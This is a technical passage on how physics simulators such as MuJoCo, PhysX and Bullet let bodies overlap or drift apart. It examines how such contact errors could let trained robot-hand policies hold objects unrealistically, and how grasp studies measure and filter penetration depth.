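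The regulariser also softens friction, so an object that should stick to a slope creeps slowly down it. By the same arithmetic as above, an object held by one contact on a 10-degree slope would creep at roughly 2 millimetres per second at the default settings. This error usually makes a policy's task harder, for instance by letting a held object slip. MuJoCo offers an optional extra pass that suppresses the slip, but its developers call the pass ad hoc and have seen it cause instabilities.

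### Force across a gap

MuJoCo's model lets loaded bodies overlap when they should only touch, but it can also make the opposite error and apply contact force between sliding bodies that have already separated. This second error comes from the simplification that makes friction a convex problem.

Under the exact laws, a body that slides along a floor neither rises nor sinks. The convex model replaces this condition with a weaker one, which requires the contact force and the contact velocity to be perpendicular. Let f be the normal force, μ the friction coefficient, s the sliding speed and u the speed at which the bodies separate. Friction opposes the sliding with a force of μ × f, so the condition becomes

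f × u − μ × f × s = 0, and therefore u = μ × s

The floor keeps pushing the body while it rises at μ times its sliding speed. Le Lidec and colleagues cite an earlier result for the height at which this stops:

gap = time step × μ × s

With a 2-millisecond step, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a sliding speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 1 millimetre. It shrinks with shorter steps or slower sliding, and disappears when the contact sticks. Users can also make MuJoCo's contacts act from a distance to help optimisation, but the gap occurs without that option.

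Le Lidec and colleagues tested the convex model by giving a cube a sideways velocity on a flat plane. The cube began to bounce, although nothing had pushed it upwards. The energy it lost to friction also differed markedly from the exact value, which can be calculated for this case. Of the models they compared, only the unsimplified one came close to that value.

They then measured how the error depends on the time step. In the test, a horizontal force on a 1-kilogram cube grew from 0 to 20 newtons over one second. The cube had 20-centimetre sides and a friction coefficient of 0.4. They compared the convex model with a simulation of the unsimplified laws that used a step of 0.01 milliseconds. The convex model's deviation from this reference grew in proportion to its time step, and the cube slid at a height also proportional to the step.

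After one second the cube would be moving at about 6.5 metres per second, which gives a gap of 2.6 millimetres at a step of 1 millisecond. The researchers acknowledge that the test exaggerates the effect, because few robots slide that fast. A foot slipping at 0.2 metres per second would rise by less than 0.1 millimetres. This fits their walking tests, described earlier, in which the convex model mattered only where the feet slipped.

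These results apply to MuJoCo only indirectly. Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own versions of the solvers to compare them in one program, and the cube tests used a convex solver with perfectly hard contact. MuJoCo activates a contact only once the bodies overlap, unless the user sets a margin. A sliding body in MuJoCo should therefore sink less deeply into the surface, or make small hops, instead of hovering steadily at the height given by the formula.

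In principle, a policy could exploit the lift. The convex condition makes the total power at a sliding contact zero, so at that instant the contact turns sliding motion into upward motion instead of heat. A simulated robot that skidded would therefore lose less energy than a real one. Le Lidec and colleagues used no learned policies, so their work does not show whether a policy would learn to exploit the lift.

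The team also varied the softness of the contact directly, in a simulation where Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, stood still while a horizontal force pushed it. The normal forces changed in proportion to the softness. When friction was soft too, the feet oscillated sideways instead of staying put. The softness also helped by removing spurious forces that the feet would otherwise have exerted against one another.

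### A humanoid dropped on the floor

Howell and colleagues published the largest overlap for MuJoCo among these comparisons. They simulated dropping Atlas, a humanoid robot modelled with 31 bodies, 36 control inputs and four contact points on each foot, onto a flat floor. They measured how far the feet sank in MuJoCo and in their own engine, Dojo, which enforces rigid contact.

| Time step | MuJoCo | Dojo |
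|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Simulation failed | Above the floor |
| 10 ms | 28 mm below the floor | Above the floor |
| 1 ms | 46 mm below the floor | Above the floor |

Dojo's feet stopped less than 0.00001 millimetres above the floor in every run.

In MuJoCo, the overlap was greater at the shorter time step. The softness of the contact probably determined the depth, because an error caused by bodies travelling too far between checks would have shrunk with a shorter step. A user who sees robots sinking into the floor may get no improvement from shortening the step and would have to change solref or solimp instead.

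Abuelsamen treats the penetration of tens of millimetres as a brief effect of the drop, and the impact formula supports this. At default settings, a standing robot would sink only about 1 millimetre under its own weight. A single body would sink 28 millimetres if it landed at 3.8 metres per second, after a fall of about 0.7 metres, and 46 millimetres if it landed at 6.3 metres per second, after a fall of about 2 metres. Softer settings, or the weight of the torso bearing down behind the foot, would produce the same depths at lower speeds.

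The comparison shows that MuJoCo can produce an overlap several centimetres deep with an ordinary robot model, but it does not give a typical depth for walking or grasping. Abuelsamen warns against ranking engines by such figures because published tests differ in load, mass and type of motion. For example, the much smaller depths reported for Drake, another robotics simulator, are calculated limits for a point mass at rest.

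### Are real materials this soft?

MuJoCo's documentation describes soft and rigid contact as approximations to physical reality, each with its own strengths. It argues that all real materials deform and that engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch the world soft on purpose.

They use the same argument to defend how sliding contacts behave. When a compressed material pushes two bodies apart, the force and the separating speed are both positive, which the rigid rule forbids. An object resting on a soft surface should also rise a little when someone pushes it sideways. They conclude that departing from the rigid rule makes the simulation more realistic in such cases.

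The default depth is plausible for a rubber part. According to Hertz's standard formula for elastic contact, a soft rubber ball with a radius of 10 millimetres and an elastic modulus of 2 megapascals compresses by about 2.7 millimetres when pressed against a hard flat surface with a force of 50 newtons. This is close to the 2 millimetres in the wall case. A steel ball of the same size, pressed against a steel plate under the same load, compresses by about 0.002 millimetres, a thousand times less. MuJoCo applies the same defaults to both materials unless the user changes them.

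The way the default stiffness depends on mass is harder to defend. MuJoCo calculates the stiffness from the bodies' effective mass and the time constant, not from material properties. A 1-gram cube and a 1,000-kilogram cube therefore sink equally far into the same floor, whereas on a real soft surface the heavier cube would sink much further. A rubber fingertip also becomes stiffer if the designer attaches it to a heavier link. Le Lidec and colleagues object to the regulariser on these grounds, regarding it as a numerical trick with "no physical purpose". They say Drake chooses the softness in a more physical way.

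The model also omits the time that real soft materials take to recover their shape. If a finger presses into foam, withdraws and quickly presses again, the foam pushes back less because it has not yet recovered. MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that their engine assumes every object regains its shape before the next contact. Softness also cannot justify force across an open gap, because a compressed surface stops pushing once the other body has left it.

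The developers' argument is therefore strongest for contacts whose settings have been matched to the real parts, for example by fitting the stiffness to recorded impacts. They say that a soft model needs enough adjustable parameters to suit different materials. The argument gives little support for using default settings on a metal peg or a hard plastic case. The extra millimetres of penetration in those contacts exist only in the simulator, so a policy that depends on them meets the definition of a contact exploit.

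### Engines that inherit the model

Several newer engines, including MuJoCo Warp, use the same approach. According to Abuelsamen's survey, MuJoCo Warp keeps solref and solimp, so objects should sink as far there as in the original engine if these settings are unchanged. MuJoCo Warp lacks the optional pass that suppresses slip, according to the same survey, so users who relied on it to hold objects in place would have to adjust the friction settings instead.

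Newton, one of the two engines available in Isaac Lab 3.0, offers several solvers. One wraps MuJoCo Warp and uses its soft contacts, while others handle contact differently. Knowing that a simulation ran in Newton is therefore not enough to predict how deep a loaded contact will sink.

Abuelsamen also classes the contact model of Genesis, a simulator for rigid and deformable bodies, as soft, but its default stiffness may differ from MuJoCo's. To find out, a user would have to check the settings or measure how far a resting object sinks into the surface beneath it.

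Readers can't always tell from the name of the training framework which physics engine a published policy was trained on. A policy trained in Isaac Lab may have learned on MuJoCo's soft constraints or on PhysX, and Abuelsamen points out that the two produce different contact errors. He recommends that researchers report the physics engine and solver as well as the framework.

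## Penetration correction in PhysX and Bullet

PhysX and Bullet normally treat contact as rigid, but some overlap remains because their solvers stop iterating before they reach an exact solution. The engines then add velocity to the overlapping bodies to push them apart. A policy could exploit either the overlap or the added velocity.

### Solving contacts one at a time

PhysX and Bullet both compute impulses. An impulse is a force multiplied by the time it acts, and it equals the change in a body's momentum. At each time step, the solver goes through the contacts one at a time, applying the impulse that stops the two bodies from moving into each other.

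Every impulse changes the velocities of both bodies, which can undo the solver's work at a neighbouring contact, so the solver repeats the whole pass several times. This method is called projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS). Roblox's *Improving simulation performance advanced physics solver* (2020) describes the usual compromise between running enough passes to avoid leaving bodies in visibly impossible positions and keeping the solver fast.

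Suppose a heavy box rests on a light box, which rests on the floor. Gravity gives both a small downward speed at the start of the step. The solver stops the light box at the floor, then turns to the contact between the boxes. The impulse that brings the two boxes to the same speed hardly slows the heavy one, and it sets the light one moving downwards again. If M is the mass of the upper box and m the mass of the lower one, each pass leaves the upper box with this fraction of its speed:

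M / (M + m)

| Upper mass ÷ lower mass | Speed left after 4 passes | Passes needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 2 |
| 1 | 6% | 7 |
| 10 | 68% | 49 |
| 100 | 96% | 463 |

With a mass ratio of 100, four passes and a 5-millisecond step, the light box would sink 0.24 millimetres into the floor in the first step and about twice as far in the second. Le Lidec and colleagues stacked two cubes with a mass ratio of a million, which by the same formula would have needed more than four million passes. Some engines reuse the impulses from the previous step as a first guess, which helps when nothing is moving.

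The stability of a stack depends on the order of the masses as much as their ratio. In *Multi-Level "Weight" Simulation*, a thread on Bullet's forum, one contributor notes that a 100-pound box on top of a 1-pound box often squeezes the lower box out sideways, while the stack is very stable with the lighter box on top.

A robot arm pressing a small part against a table is like the unstable stack. If the arm has an effective mass of 1 kilogram and the part weighs 10 grams, the mass ratio is 100. A stronger push increases the overlap proportionally, because it produces more approach speed and the passes remove a fixed fraction of that speed.

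The extreme case is a kinematic body, which follows a prescribed path whatever it hits. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* warns that such a body can push an ordinary object deep into a wall, because nothing pushes the kinematic body back.

Large numbers of contacts cause a similar problem. In a stack of ten boxes, if the solver starts at the top, the floor's support travels up by only one box per pass, so four passes would not bring it to the top box. A hand holding an object at many points also has many contacts that affect one another.

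By default, PhysX runs four passes with penetration correction and one without it. NVIDIA suggests reconsidering the simulation's design if it needs more than 30 passes. Users can request more passes for a single body, but according to NVIDIA's *Simulation*, PhysX on a GPU solves the whole scene as one group and gives every body the highest number requested. Adding passes to resolve one difficult contact more accurately therefore slows the whole scene.

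### Contact offset and rest offset

PhysX reduces overlap by starting to compute a contact before the bodies touch. Each collision shape has two distances, which NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* defines as follows:

- The contact offset determines when the engine begins to compute a contact. It does so once the gap between two shapes is smaller than the sum of their contact offsets. The default offset is 2 centimetres, so contacts start at a gap of 4 centimetres.
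- The rest offset determines where the bodies should come to rest. If the two rest offsets add up to zero, the shapes should just touch. A positive sum leaves an air gap, and a negative sum makes them overlap by that distance.

Early detection lets the solver slow a body before it touches a surface. In the first section's example, where a foot sank 9 millimetres into the floor in one step, the solver could instead slow the foot from 2 to 0.2 metres per second, so that it just reached the floor.

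A negative rest offset is useful when collision shapes are slightly larger than the visible objects, because letting the shapes overlap makes the objects appear to touch. But if a user copies the setting to a part whose collision shape is accurate, the policy can exploit overlap that the solver does not correct.

Bodies can overlap even with a rest offset of zero. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum stacked cubes with this setting and found that PhysX still reported overlaps (*Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact*). The respondent advised ignoring penetration below a small threshold.

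### Baumgarte correction

To remove the overlap that remains, PhysX uses Baumgarte stabilisation, which adds a separating velocity in proportion to the depth. An NVIDIA developer explained the calculation in *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, a forum thread started by a user who wanted to evaluate robotic grippers:

added velocity = factor × depth / time step

The factor lies between 0 and 1. It is fixed at 0.8 in PhysX 4, and PhysX 5 adjusts it automatically. For an overlap of 2 millimetres and a step of 5 milliseconds, a factor of 0.8 gives

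0.8 × 0.002 / 0.005 = 0.32 metres per second

In one simulation step the body moves 1.6 millimetres, leaving 0.4 millimetres of overlap. If it then kept its speed, it would rise about 5 millimetres further. A 1-kilogram foot would gain 0.05 joules.

Shortening the time step increases the added velocity, unlike with the springs described earlier. The same 2 millimetres would give 1.6 metres per second at a 1-millisecond step, and the foot would gain 25 times as much energy. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies may fly apart if a user drastically shortens the step during a simulation. Bodies can also fly apart if they overlap when the simulation starts.

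Whether the correction adds energy also depends on how the overlap formed. If a foot enters the floor at speed v during a single step, it sinks by at most v multiplied by the time step. The correction then sends it back at no more than 0.8 × v, so the foot cannot gain energy from that overlap alone. A part that sinks in slowly over many steps can gain energy, because it might enter at a few millimetres per second and leave at 0.32 metres per second. A policy would therefore gain more energy by pressing a part slowly into a badly solved contact than by striking the ground hard.

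Box2D (2024), a comparison of solvers from another physics engine's developers, describes the method as crude but needing little computation. The method's main drawbacks are that it is physically inaccurate and can create energy and jitter if the factor is badly tuned. The comparison's example uses a factor of 0.2, which would give a speed of only 0.08 metres per second in the case above but would take longer to remove the overlap.

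### How velocity iterations remove the added speed

PhysX tries to correct the body's position without leaving it with extra speed. The developer's account describes three stages in each time step:

1. Position iterations solve the contacts with the added velocity included.
2. The engine uses the resulting velocities to move the bodies.
3. Velocity iterations solve the contacts again without the added velocity. The bodies carry the new velocities into the next step.

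Suppose the 1-kilogram foot rests on the floor and overlaps it by 2 millimetres. The position iterations apply an upward impulse of about 0.37 newton-seconds, of which 0.05 supports the foot against gravity and 0.32 separates it from the floor. A velocity iteration can then remove the 0.32 by applying a negative impulse. The total impulse at the contact must stay positive, so the floor never pulls the foot down. The foot has moved up 1.6 millimetres but has no upward speed left.

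One velocity iteration is enough for a single contact, but not always for several. In the stack with a mass ratio of 100, each velocity iteration would remove only about 1% of the upper box's surplus speed, for the same reason that the solver was slow to stop the box. With no velocity iterations, the solver skips this stage.

Running too few solver iterations also distorts the reported contact forces. PhysX reports the forces that remain after all iterations, and the developer acknowledges that these may still include penetration correction. A reward that depends on contact force, such as a penalty for stamping, would then partly measure the solver's error.

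### PGS and TGS

PhysX has a second solver, Temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS), which corrects overlap more gently. PGS makes all its passes over the same contact distances and then moves the bodies once. TGS divides the time step into one substep per position iteration. In each substep it makes one pass, then moves the bodies, so the next pass uses updated distances. NVIDIA's slide presentation *PhysX 4 raising the fidelity and performance of physics simulation in games* used a chain of bodies with a mass ratio of 10,000 to illustrate that TGS approaches the correct answer faster than PGS.

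The smaller substeps also reduce the leftover speed. Suppose TGS divides a 5-millisecond step into four and corrects 80% of the remaining overlap in each substep. An overlap of 2 millimetres would produce a speed of 1.28 metres per second in the first substep but only 0.01 in the last, because almost no overlap would remain by then. PhysX 5 varies the percentage it corrects, so the actual speeds will differ. According to NVIDIA's documentation, quoted in *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, the energy benefit depends on how close the solver gets to the correct answer.

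NVIDIA's advice on velocity iterations is somewhat inconsistent. *Rigid Body Dynamics* recommends one by default but notes that TGS often works well with none unless the scene starts with large overlaps. The *Best Practices Guide* suggests increasing the number when overlapping bodies fly apart. *Known Physics Limitations* recommends zero or very few for several problems with TGS, including excessive force readings at robot joints.

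Robot training often uses the lower end of this range. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, a settings file for walking robots, specifies TGS with four position iterations, no velocity iterations and a 5-millisecond step. For a foot on flat ground, the substeps would probably remove most of the added speed. But if the robot wedges a light part between heavier ones, the solver may leave both overlap and separating speed.

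Users cannot easily check how far the solver was from the correct answer. PhysX can report a residual, which is meant to measure the remaining error, but NVIDIA warns that it found the residual unreliable in its own tests. Repeating a run with more solver iterations is a better check.

### The cap on separation speed

PhysX also has a setting, the maximum depenetration velocity, that limits the speed penetration correction can add. LeggedGym-Ex sets it to 1 metre per second. An overlap of 20 millimetres would otherwise give a 1-kilogram foot a speed of 3.2 metres per second and 5.1 joules of energy, but with this cap the foot can gain at most 0.5 joules.

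The cap does not affect shallow overlaps. At a 5-millisecond step and a factor of 0.8, it applies only when the overlap exceeds 6.25 millimetres, or about 1.6 millimetres if TGS divides the step into four. Under PGS, it would not reduce the 0.32 metres per second in the worked example.

A lower cap would catch more of these cases and reduce the energy available from overlap, but it can also keep bodies from separating. According to the Unity game engine's documentation for *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, a setting of the same kind, bodies may fail to separate if the value is too small. A policy that presses continuously could then keep one part inside another for longer, which can make it easier to hold objects in an impossible position.

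Since version 5.1, PhysX has let users replace the rigid contact with a damped spring. The overlap then depends on the load and the spring's stiffness, much as in MuJoCo's soft contacts.

### Bullet's contact settings

Bullet uses the same general approach. Its default solver applies impulses to one contact after another. The *Bullet 2.82 Physics SDK Manual* (Coumans, 2013) warns that a heavy object on a very light one makes the simulation unstable, and recommends keeping masses close to 1.

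Small parts need shorter time steps. Coumans advises keeping moving objects at least 20 centimetres in size at Bullet's default rate of 60 steps per second, and using at least 300 steps per second for a 1-centimetre die. In its first step from rest, a falling die moves 2.7 millimetres at 60 steps per second, more than a quarter of its width, but only 0.1 millimetres at 300. Robot fingertips and pegs are far smaller than 20 centimetres, so settings meant for games do not suit them.

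Bullet also surrounds many collision shapes with a margin, 4 centimetres thick by default, to make collision detection more reliable. It shrinks the inner shape of a box to compensate, but adds the margin to the outside of cylinders, cones and irregular convex shapes, which leaves a visible gap. A grasp or insertion can therefore go wrong in Bullet because the parts are effectively too large, as well as because they overlap.

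Most robotics users set Bullet's contact behaviour through PyBullet. Coumans and Bai (2017), in *PyBullet Quickstart Guide*, list the main options:

- The error reduction parameter (ERP) is Bullet's version of the Baumgarte factor. It is the fraction of an error that the solver tries to remove in one step. PyBullet has separate values for contacts, friction and other constraints such as joints.
- The number of solver iterations is a maximum. The solver may stop earlier if the remaining velocity error falls below a threshold that the user has chosen.
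- Split impulse separates position correction from velocity correction, to prevent very large recovery forces. The user can set a depth below which Bullet does not apply it.
- Contact stiffness and contact damping turn a rigid contact into a damped spring.

Split impulse serves the same purpose as PhysX's velocity iterations, but it works only with maximal coordinates, where the engine treats every link of a robot as a separate body and holds the links together with constraints. PyBullet normally describes a robot by its joint angles instead, and Coumans and Bai label maximal coordinates experimental. Speed from penetration correction can therefore remain in an ordinary PyBullet robot's motion. With a contact ERP of 0.2, a 2-millimetre overlap at a 5-millisecond step would add 0.08 metres per second, enough to lift a foot by about 0.3 millimetres.

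A related quantity, constraint force mixing (CFM), lets a contact give way in proportion to the force on it. A value of zero makes the contact rigid, and larger values make it softer. Bullet calculates both ERP and CFM from the contact stiffness k, the damping b and the time step h:

ERP = h × k / (h × k + b)

CFM = 1 / (h × k + b)

For a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a damping of 632 newton-seconds per metre and a 5-millisecond step, the ERP is 0.44 and the CFM is 0.0009. Under a steady load, the overlap equals the load divided by the stiffness, so 50 newtons would produce an overlap of 0.5 millimetres. Unlike the leftover error of a rigid contact, this overlap does not depend on the time step or, once the solver has settled, on the number of solver passes.

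These settings can make Bullet's contacts more or less like those of a real material, but a contact can be stable without being realistic. A later section compares Bullet with recorded impacts.

### Tunnelling and missing contacts

All the methods above require the engine to detect that two bodies are close. Most simulators check only once per time step, so a fast or thin body can pass through a wall between checks, an error known as tunnelling.

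For example, a 10-millimetre object has to travel at least 15 millimetres to pass completely through a 5-millimetre wall. With a 5-millisecond step, it could do this between two collision checks if it moved faster than 3 metres per second. A PhysX contact offset of 1 centimetre on both bodies would raise that threshold to about 11 metres per second, because the engine would detect the object up to 2 centimetres from either side of the wall.

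Slower objects can also end up on the wrong side of a thin wall. If a step ends with an object more than halfway through the wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side, in which case penetration correction pushes the object through.

Continuous collision detection (CCD) looks for contacts along a body's path between two checks. PhysX offers several forms, which *Advanced Collision Detection* describes:

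- Sweep-based CCD finds the moment of first impact and stops the body there. By default it does this once per step and discards any time left over, so a body may appear to stutter.
- Speculative CCD enlarges the contact offset according to the body's motion and relies on the ordinary solver to prevent a crossing. It is cheaper and also catches fast rotations. It can fail if a collision or joint accelerates the body during the step.
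- Raycast CCD checks afterwards whether a line from the body's old centre to its new one crosses a surface. It is simple and often cheaper, but a small body can slip through a crack, and the supplied version does not work for the links of a jointed robot.

Sweep-based CCD is often turned off in GPU training. In Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration*, the example settings for manipulation tasks with many contacts disable it, although they allow up to 64 position iterations. The added computation is probably one reason, since every check runs in thousands of copies of the scene. Most robot parts also move slowly enough for contact offsets to detect their collisions.

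Continuous collision detection (CCD) would not necessarily stop a policy that slowly pushes a part through a wall. Comments in the PhysX source code, reproduced on codebrowser.dev, describe objects drifting through each other when the solver cannot find a consistent solution, for instance when a constraint drags an object through a wall. A stricter CCD setting stops the drift but can make objects jam. The peg-insertion policies in Isaac Gym, covered in a later section, had the same kind of opportunity to push parts through each other.

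Contacts can also disappear because the simulator runs out of memory. When PhysX runs on a graphics processor, it cannot enlarge its contact storage during a run. If the storage is too small, the simulation may crash or silently drop contacts, letting the bodies pass through each other without resistance. The default sizes suit walking tasks with a few hundred copies of the scene, but large manipulation tasks often need more. Isaac Lab advises users to treat a run as failed if it produces any warning about full storage. If users ignore these warnings, a policy could learn to crowd many contacts together until some vanish.

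### The three engines compared

The gains in the last column are possibilities that follow from each engine's contact method, not a list of documented exploits.

| Engine | What permits overlap | What pushes bodies apart | What a policy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Soft contacts that yield further under a heavier load | A contact force that includes a damped return to the surface | Extra reach or a deeper grip by pressing harder |
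| PhysX | Too few solver passes, especially when a strong arm presses a light part; missed or dropped contacts | Baumgarte velocity, limited by a cap and reduced by velocity iterations or TGS substeps | A way through an obstacle under sustained force; some leftover separation speed |
| Bullet | Too few solver passes; missed contacts; low contact stiffness if the user sets it | A velocity set by the contact ERP, with split impulse only in maximal coordinates | A way through an obstacle; separation speed that stays in the motion of an ordinary jointed robot |

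## Grasps that depend on fingers sinking into the object

A robot hand usually grips an object by driving each finger towards a target position slightly inside it. On a real robot, the finger stops at the surface and its motor keeps pushing towards the target, which produces the grip. In a simulator, the finger can sink partway into the object. The object may then stay in the hand even though a real one would fall.

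### How overlap holds an object

Many simulated hands use position control, in which the motor pushes harder the further a finger is from its target. *DexGraspNet* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a large dataset of simulated grasps, used this to create grip force by moving the target of each touching finger part slightly along the direction of contact. *BODex* (2024), a method for generating grasps, similarly tests them by closing the hand from an open pose to a "squeezed pose".

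The controller and a soft contact act like two springs in series. If C is the controller's stiffness at the fingertip and K is the stiffness of the contact, then

overlap = target depth × C / (C + K)

Suppose C is 1,000 newtons per metre and the target is 10 millimetres inside the object. If the object were rigid, the finger would stop at the surface and grip with 10 newtons. With MuJoCo's defaults, a fingertip with an effective mass of 0.1 kilograms has a contact stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, so it sinks 1.7 millimetres and presses with 8.3 newtons. The softer contact weakens the grip slightly because the finger ends up closer to its target.

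Overlap can still help the hand by allowing arrangements that are impossible with real solid objects, such as a block wedged into a gap narrower than itself. Suppose a 50-millimetre block sits in a rigid 46-millimetre gap between two parts of the hand. It overlaps each side by 2 millimetres, so at the same contact stiffness each side squeezes it with 10 newtons, even if the motors apply no force. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, that would hold about 1 kilogram.

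Overlap can also change the contact normal, the direction in which the contact pushes. Engines often separate overlapping bodies along the shortest way out. If a fingertip is 6 millimetres inside the side of a block but only 4 millimetres above its underside, the shortest way out is downwards. The solver pushes the finger down and the block up until the finger supports the block from below. A real finger would have stopped at the side, but this one has passed through the block's lower edge, so the hand no longer needs friction to carry the weight.

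Deeper overlap can produce more contact points. A round fingertip touches a flat surface at a single point, which does little to stop the object from twisting. If a fingertip with a radius of 8 millimetres sinks in by 2 millimetres, the overlapping area is about 11 millimetres across. An engine that places several contact points in this area makes the object harder to twist. A real rubber fingertip also flattens against an object, so some of this effect is realistic.

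These effects follow from how engines compute contact, but the grasp studies below do not measure them separately. *Dexonomy* (2025), which generates many types of grasp, comes closest to describing their result. It rejects overlaps of more than 1 centimetre because they may make the simulation fail and keep the object from moving.

Overlap can also make a grasp fail. *BiDexGrasp* (2026), a study of two-handed grasps, lists it as a common cause of failure, along with fingers that do not reach the object.

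A simulated grasp can be too firm even without deep overlap. According to Abuelsamen, solvers that treat contacts one at a time can add false jamming forces when many contacts hold an object still. These forces disappear once the object slides.

### Planned poses and trained behaviour

Abuelsamen separates measurements of references from measurements of rollouts, which are easy to confuse. A reference is a pose or movement that researchers score before anything runs, such as a computed grasp or a human hand motion adapted to a robot. A rollout is what a trained policy does in the simulator.

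The penetration depth in a reference grasp can be smaller or larger than the depth in the policy's rollout. A planned grasp might just touch the surface, while the policy presses 3 millimetres deep to lift the object. Or a plan might put a fingertip 15 millimetres inside the object, and the solver might push most of it back out. Only the rollout depth can show that a policy relies on overlap, since the reference depth shows at most that the policy had a poor example to copy.

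When researchers adapt human motion to a robot hand, they often score the result by joint-angle error, which doesn't account for the object. Errors of a few degrees at each joint can add up along the finger and put the fingertip inside a thin object. ARCTIC, a dataset of recorded two-handed movements, labels points on the hand as touching an object even when they have gone through its surface.

Some researchers control the overlap at this stage. Abuelsamen describes TopoRetarget, a method for adapting human motion that tolerates about 1 millimetre of overlap and never allows more than 30 millimetres. Its developers report the maximum depth of overlap and the share of frames where it exceeds 2 millimetres, but they do not measure overlap again after a policy has learned to follow the motion.

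### What 113 papers report about depth

Abuelsamen's survey, published in October 2026, covers 113 papers that train or evaluate policies for multi-fingered hands. None reports how far the hand sank into the object in the simulation its own policy ran in. Among the papers for which he could determine the answer, only 12% report anything about whether the contact was physically plausible.

The survey attributes the gap to reporting practice, since the software can already supply the figure:

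- Isaac Gym, which 35 of the papers use, comes with a set of example tasks from NVIDIA. One of them, for assembly, already computes the overlap depth in every copy of the scene. The paper that introduced Isaac Gym does not mention penetration at all.
- Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports the force, the duration and an average contact point, but no measure of contact quality.
- MuJoCo can supply the depth. BODex and Dexonomy both measure it there, but for generated grasps.
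- Tactile Genesis, a simulation of touch sensors, uses the depth as its signal. Its contact sensor switches on above 0.5 millimetres and off below 0.2.

Training rarely discourages penetration either. Abuelsamen compared the rewards of 21 methods for turning an object in the hand. Three included some measure of contact between hand and object, and none penalised penetration. A policy trained with one of these methods loses no reward by sinking its fingers into the object, unless the object slips as a result.

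DexTrack, a policy that follows recorded hand movements, shows how researchers can treat overlap between the hand and the object as harmless. The paper measures penetration depth only in the input movements, and it presents the policy's tolerance of severe overlap in them as a strength. It may well be one if the policy corrects the overlap while it runs, but readers cannot tell because the paper does not measure penetration during the rollout.

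Frau-Alfaro and colleagues trained a robot hand to take an object from a second, motionless hand, and reported 94% success with a short prism over 100 simulated episodes. According to Abuelsamen, the successes include cases in which the simulator failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the motionless hand. This is a flaw in the success measure rather than a documented exploit, because there is no count of these cases and no evidence that training made them more frequent.

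One independent researcher wrote the survey, using a language model to help take notes on the papers. He warns that his search probably missed relevant work, and it did miss D-Grasp, the paper most relevant to this question, which he added three weeks after his cutoff date. His finding is therefore good evidence that few researchers measure penetration depth, but weaker evidence that nobody does.

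### D-Grasp

In *D-Grasp*, Christen, Kocabas and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to pick up and move household objects with a simulated human hand. The policy received one example pose for each grasp. It was rewarded for matching the pose, touching the object with the right parts of the hand and pressing on it. Pressing harder than a limit based on the object's weight did not increase the reward. A grasp counted as successful if the object stayed in the hand for five seconds after the researchers removed the table.

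The researchers found no overlap between the hand and the object inside the physics simulation. When they remeasured one frame from each run using detailed models of both, the average overlap was between 1.75 and 3.40 cubic centimetres, depending on the objects and the source of the example poses. The simulation had used simplified shapes for speed, and the researchers attribute the overlap to this difference. The figure therefore describes the policy's behaviour, but it was measured on detailed shapes that were not used in the simulation.

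Christen and colleagues also tested what happens without a trained policy. They placed the object in the hand, set the hand to a recorded human pose and had the controller hold that pose. In a second version, they first adjusted the pose so that the fingers reached the object's surface. These are the results for example poses that the policy had not seen in training:

| Method | All objects: success | All objects: overlap | Bowl: success | Bowl: overlap | Pitcher: success | Pitcher: overlap |
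|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pose | 35% | 4.41 cm³ | 50% | 5.83 cm³ | 50% | 7.83 cm³ |
| Adjusted pose | 50% | 9.74 cm³ | 100% | 13.44 cm³ | 50% | 25.54 cm³ |
| Trained policy | 63% | 1.77 cm³ | 50% | 1.56 cm³ | 50% | 3.08 cm³ |

The adjustment more than doubled the average overlap between hand and object and raised the success rate. For the bowl, the adjusted pose succeeded every time, while the trained policy succeeded only half the time. Christen and colleagues explain that when the overlap is large, the object can get caught in the hand's mesh and be unable to fall, and they advise never interpreting the success rate alone.

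The pitcher shows that even a very large overlap does not guarantee a hold. The bowl result also comes from only a few grasps, probably fewer than ten. On the training poses, the adjusted pose and the policy both held the bowl 62% of the time.

The false holds came from fixed poses that no learning algorithm had selected for success in the simulator, so they are not contact exploits in the sense used here. But they show that a policy trained only to keep the object from falling could earn its reward by entangling the object.

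### How grasp datasets filter for depth

Developers of grasp datasets have long checked for penetration, because their software generates millions of hand poses and many of them overlap the object. They typically limit penetration depth and test in simulation whether the hand can hold the object.

The DexGraspNet dataset contains 1.32 million grasps of 5,355 objects. *Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands* (Shao and Xiao, 2024) introduces a similar set of more than 150,000 two-handed grasps. *DexGraspNet 2.0* (2024) covers grasps in cluttered scenes. For *DexGrasp Anything*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined existing datasets with newly generated poses to obtain 3.4 million grasps.

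| Source | Simulated test | Depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The hand still touches the object after 100 steps, under each of six gravity directions | 1 mm |
| Shao and Xiao | The object stays in the hands for 2 seconds in six trials, each with a random orientation | 1.5 mm in total |
| *DexGraspNet 2.0* | The grasp resists gravity from six directions for 1 second | 2 mm |
| *Dexonomy* | The grasp resists six external forces | 10 mm |
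| Zhong and colleagues | The object moves no more than 2 cm in any direction under force | 10 mm for the hand in the object, 1 mm for the object in the hand |

Shao and Xiao's total also includes overlap between the two hands and between parts of the same hand. Dexonomy ran its test in MuJoCo, and the others used Isaac Gym.

The limits are not directly comparable, because penetration depth depends on whether it is measured from points on the hand or points on the object. Suppose the wall of a bowl, 2 millimetres thick, cuts through the middle of a finger 16 millimetres thick. No point on the finger can be more than 1 millimetre inside the wall, but points on the wall are up to 8 millimetres inside the finger. A filter with a 1-millimetre limit that checks only points on the hand would accept this grasp. When generating grasps, Wang and colleagues measured from points on the object, because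 many of their object models had walls with no thickness.

Work from 2026 also reports penetration depth as a separate score. Abuelsamen gives a maximum depth of 1.5 to 2 millimetres for BiDexGrasp's own grasps. BODex had already reported depth separately in 2024 and warned that either success or depth alone could be misleading.

### What a depth filter can show

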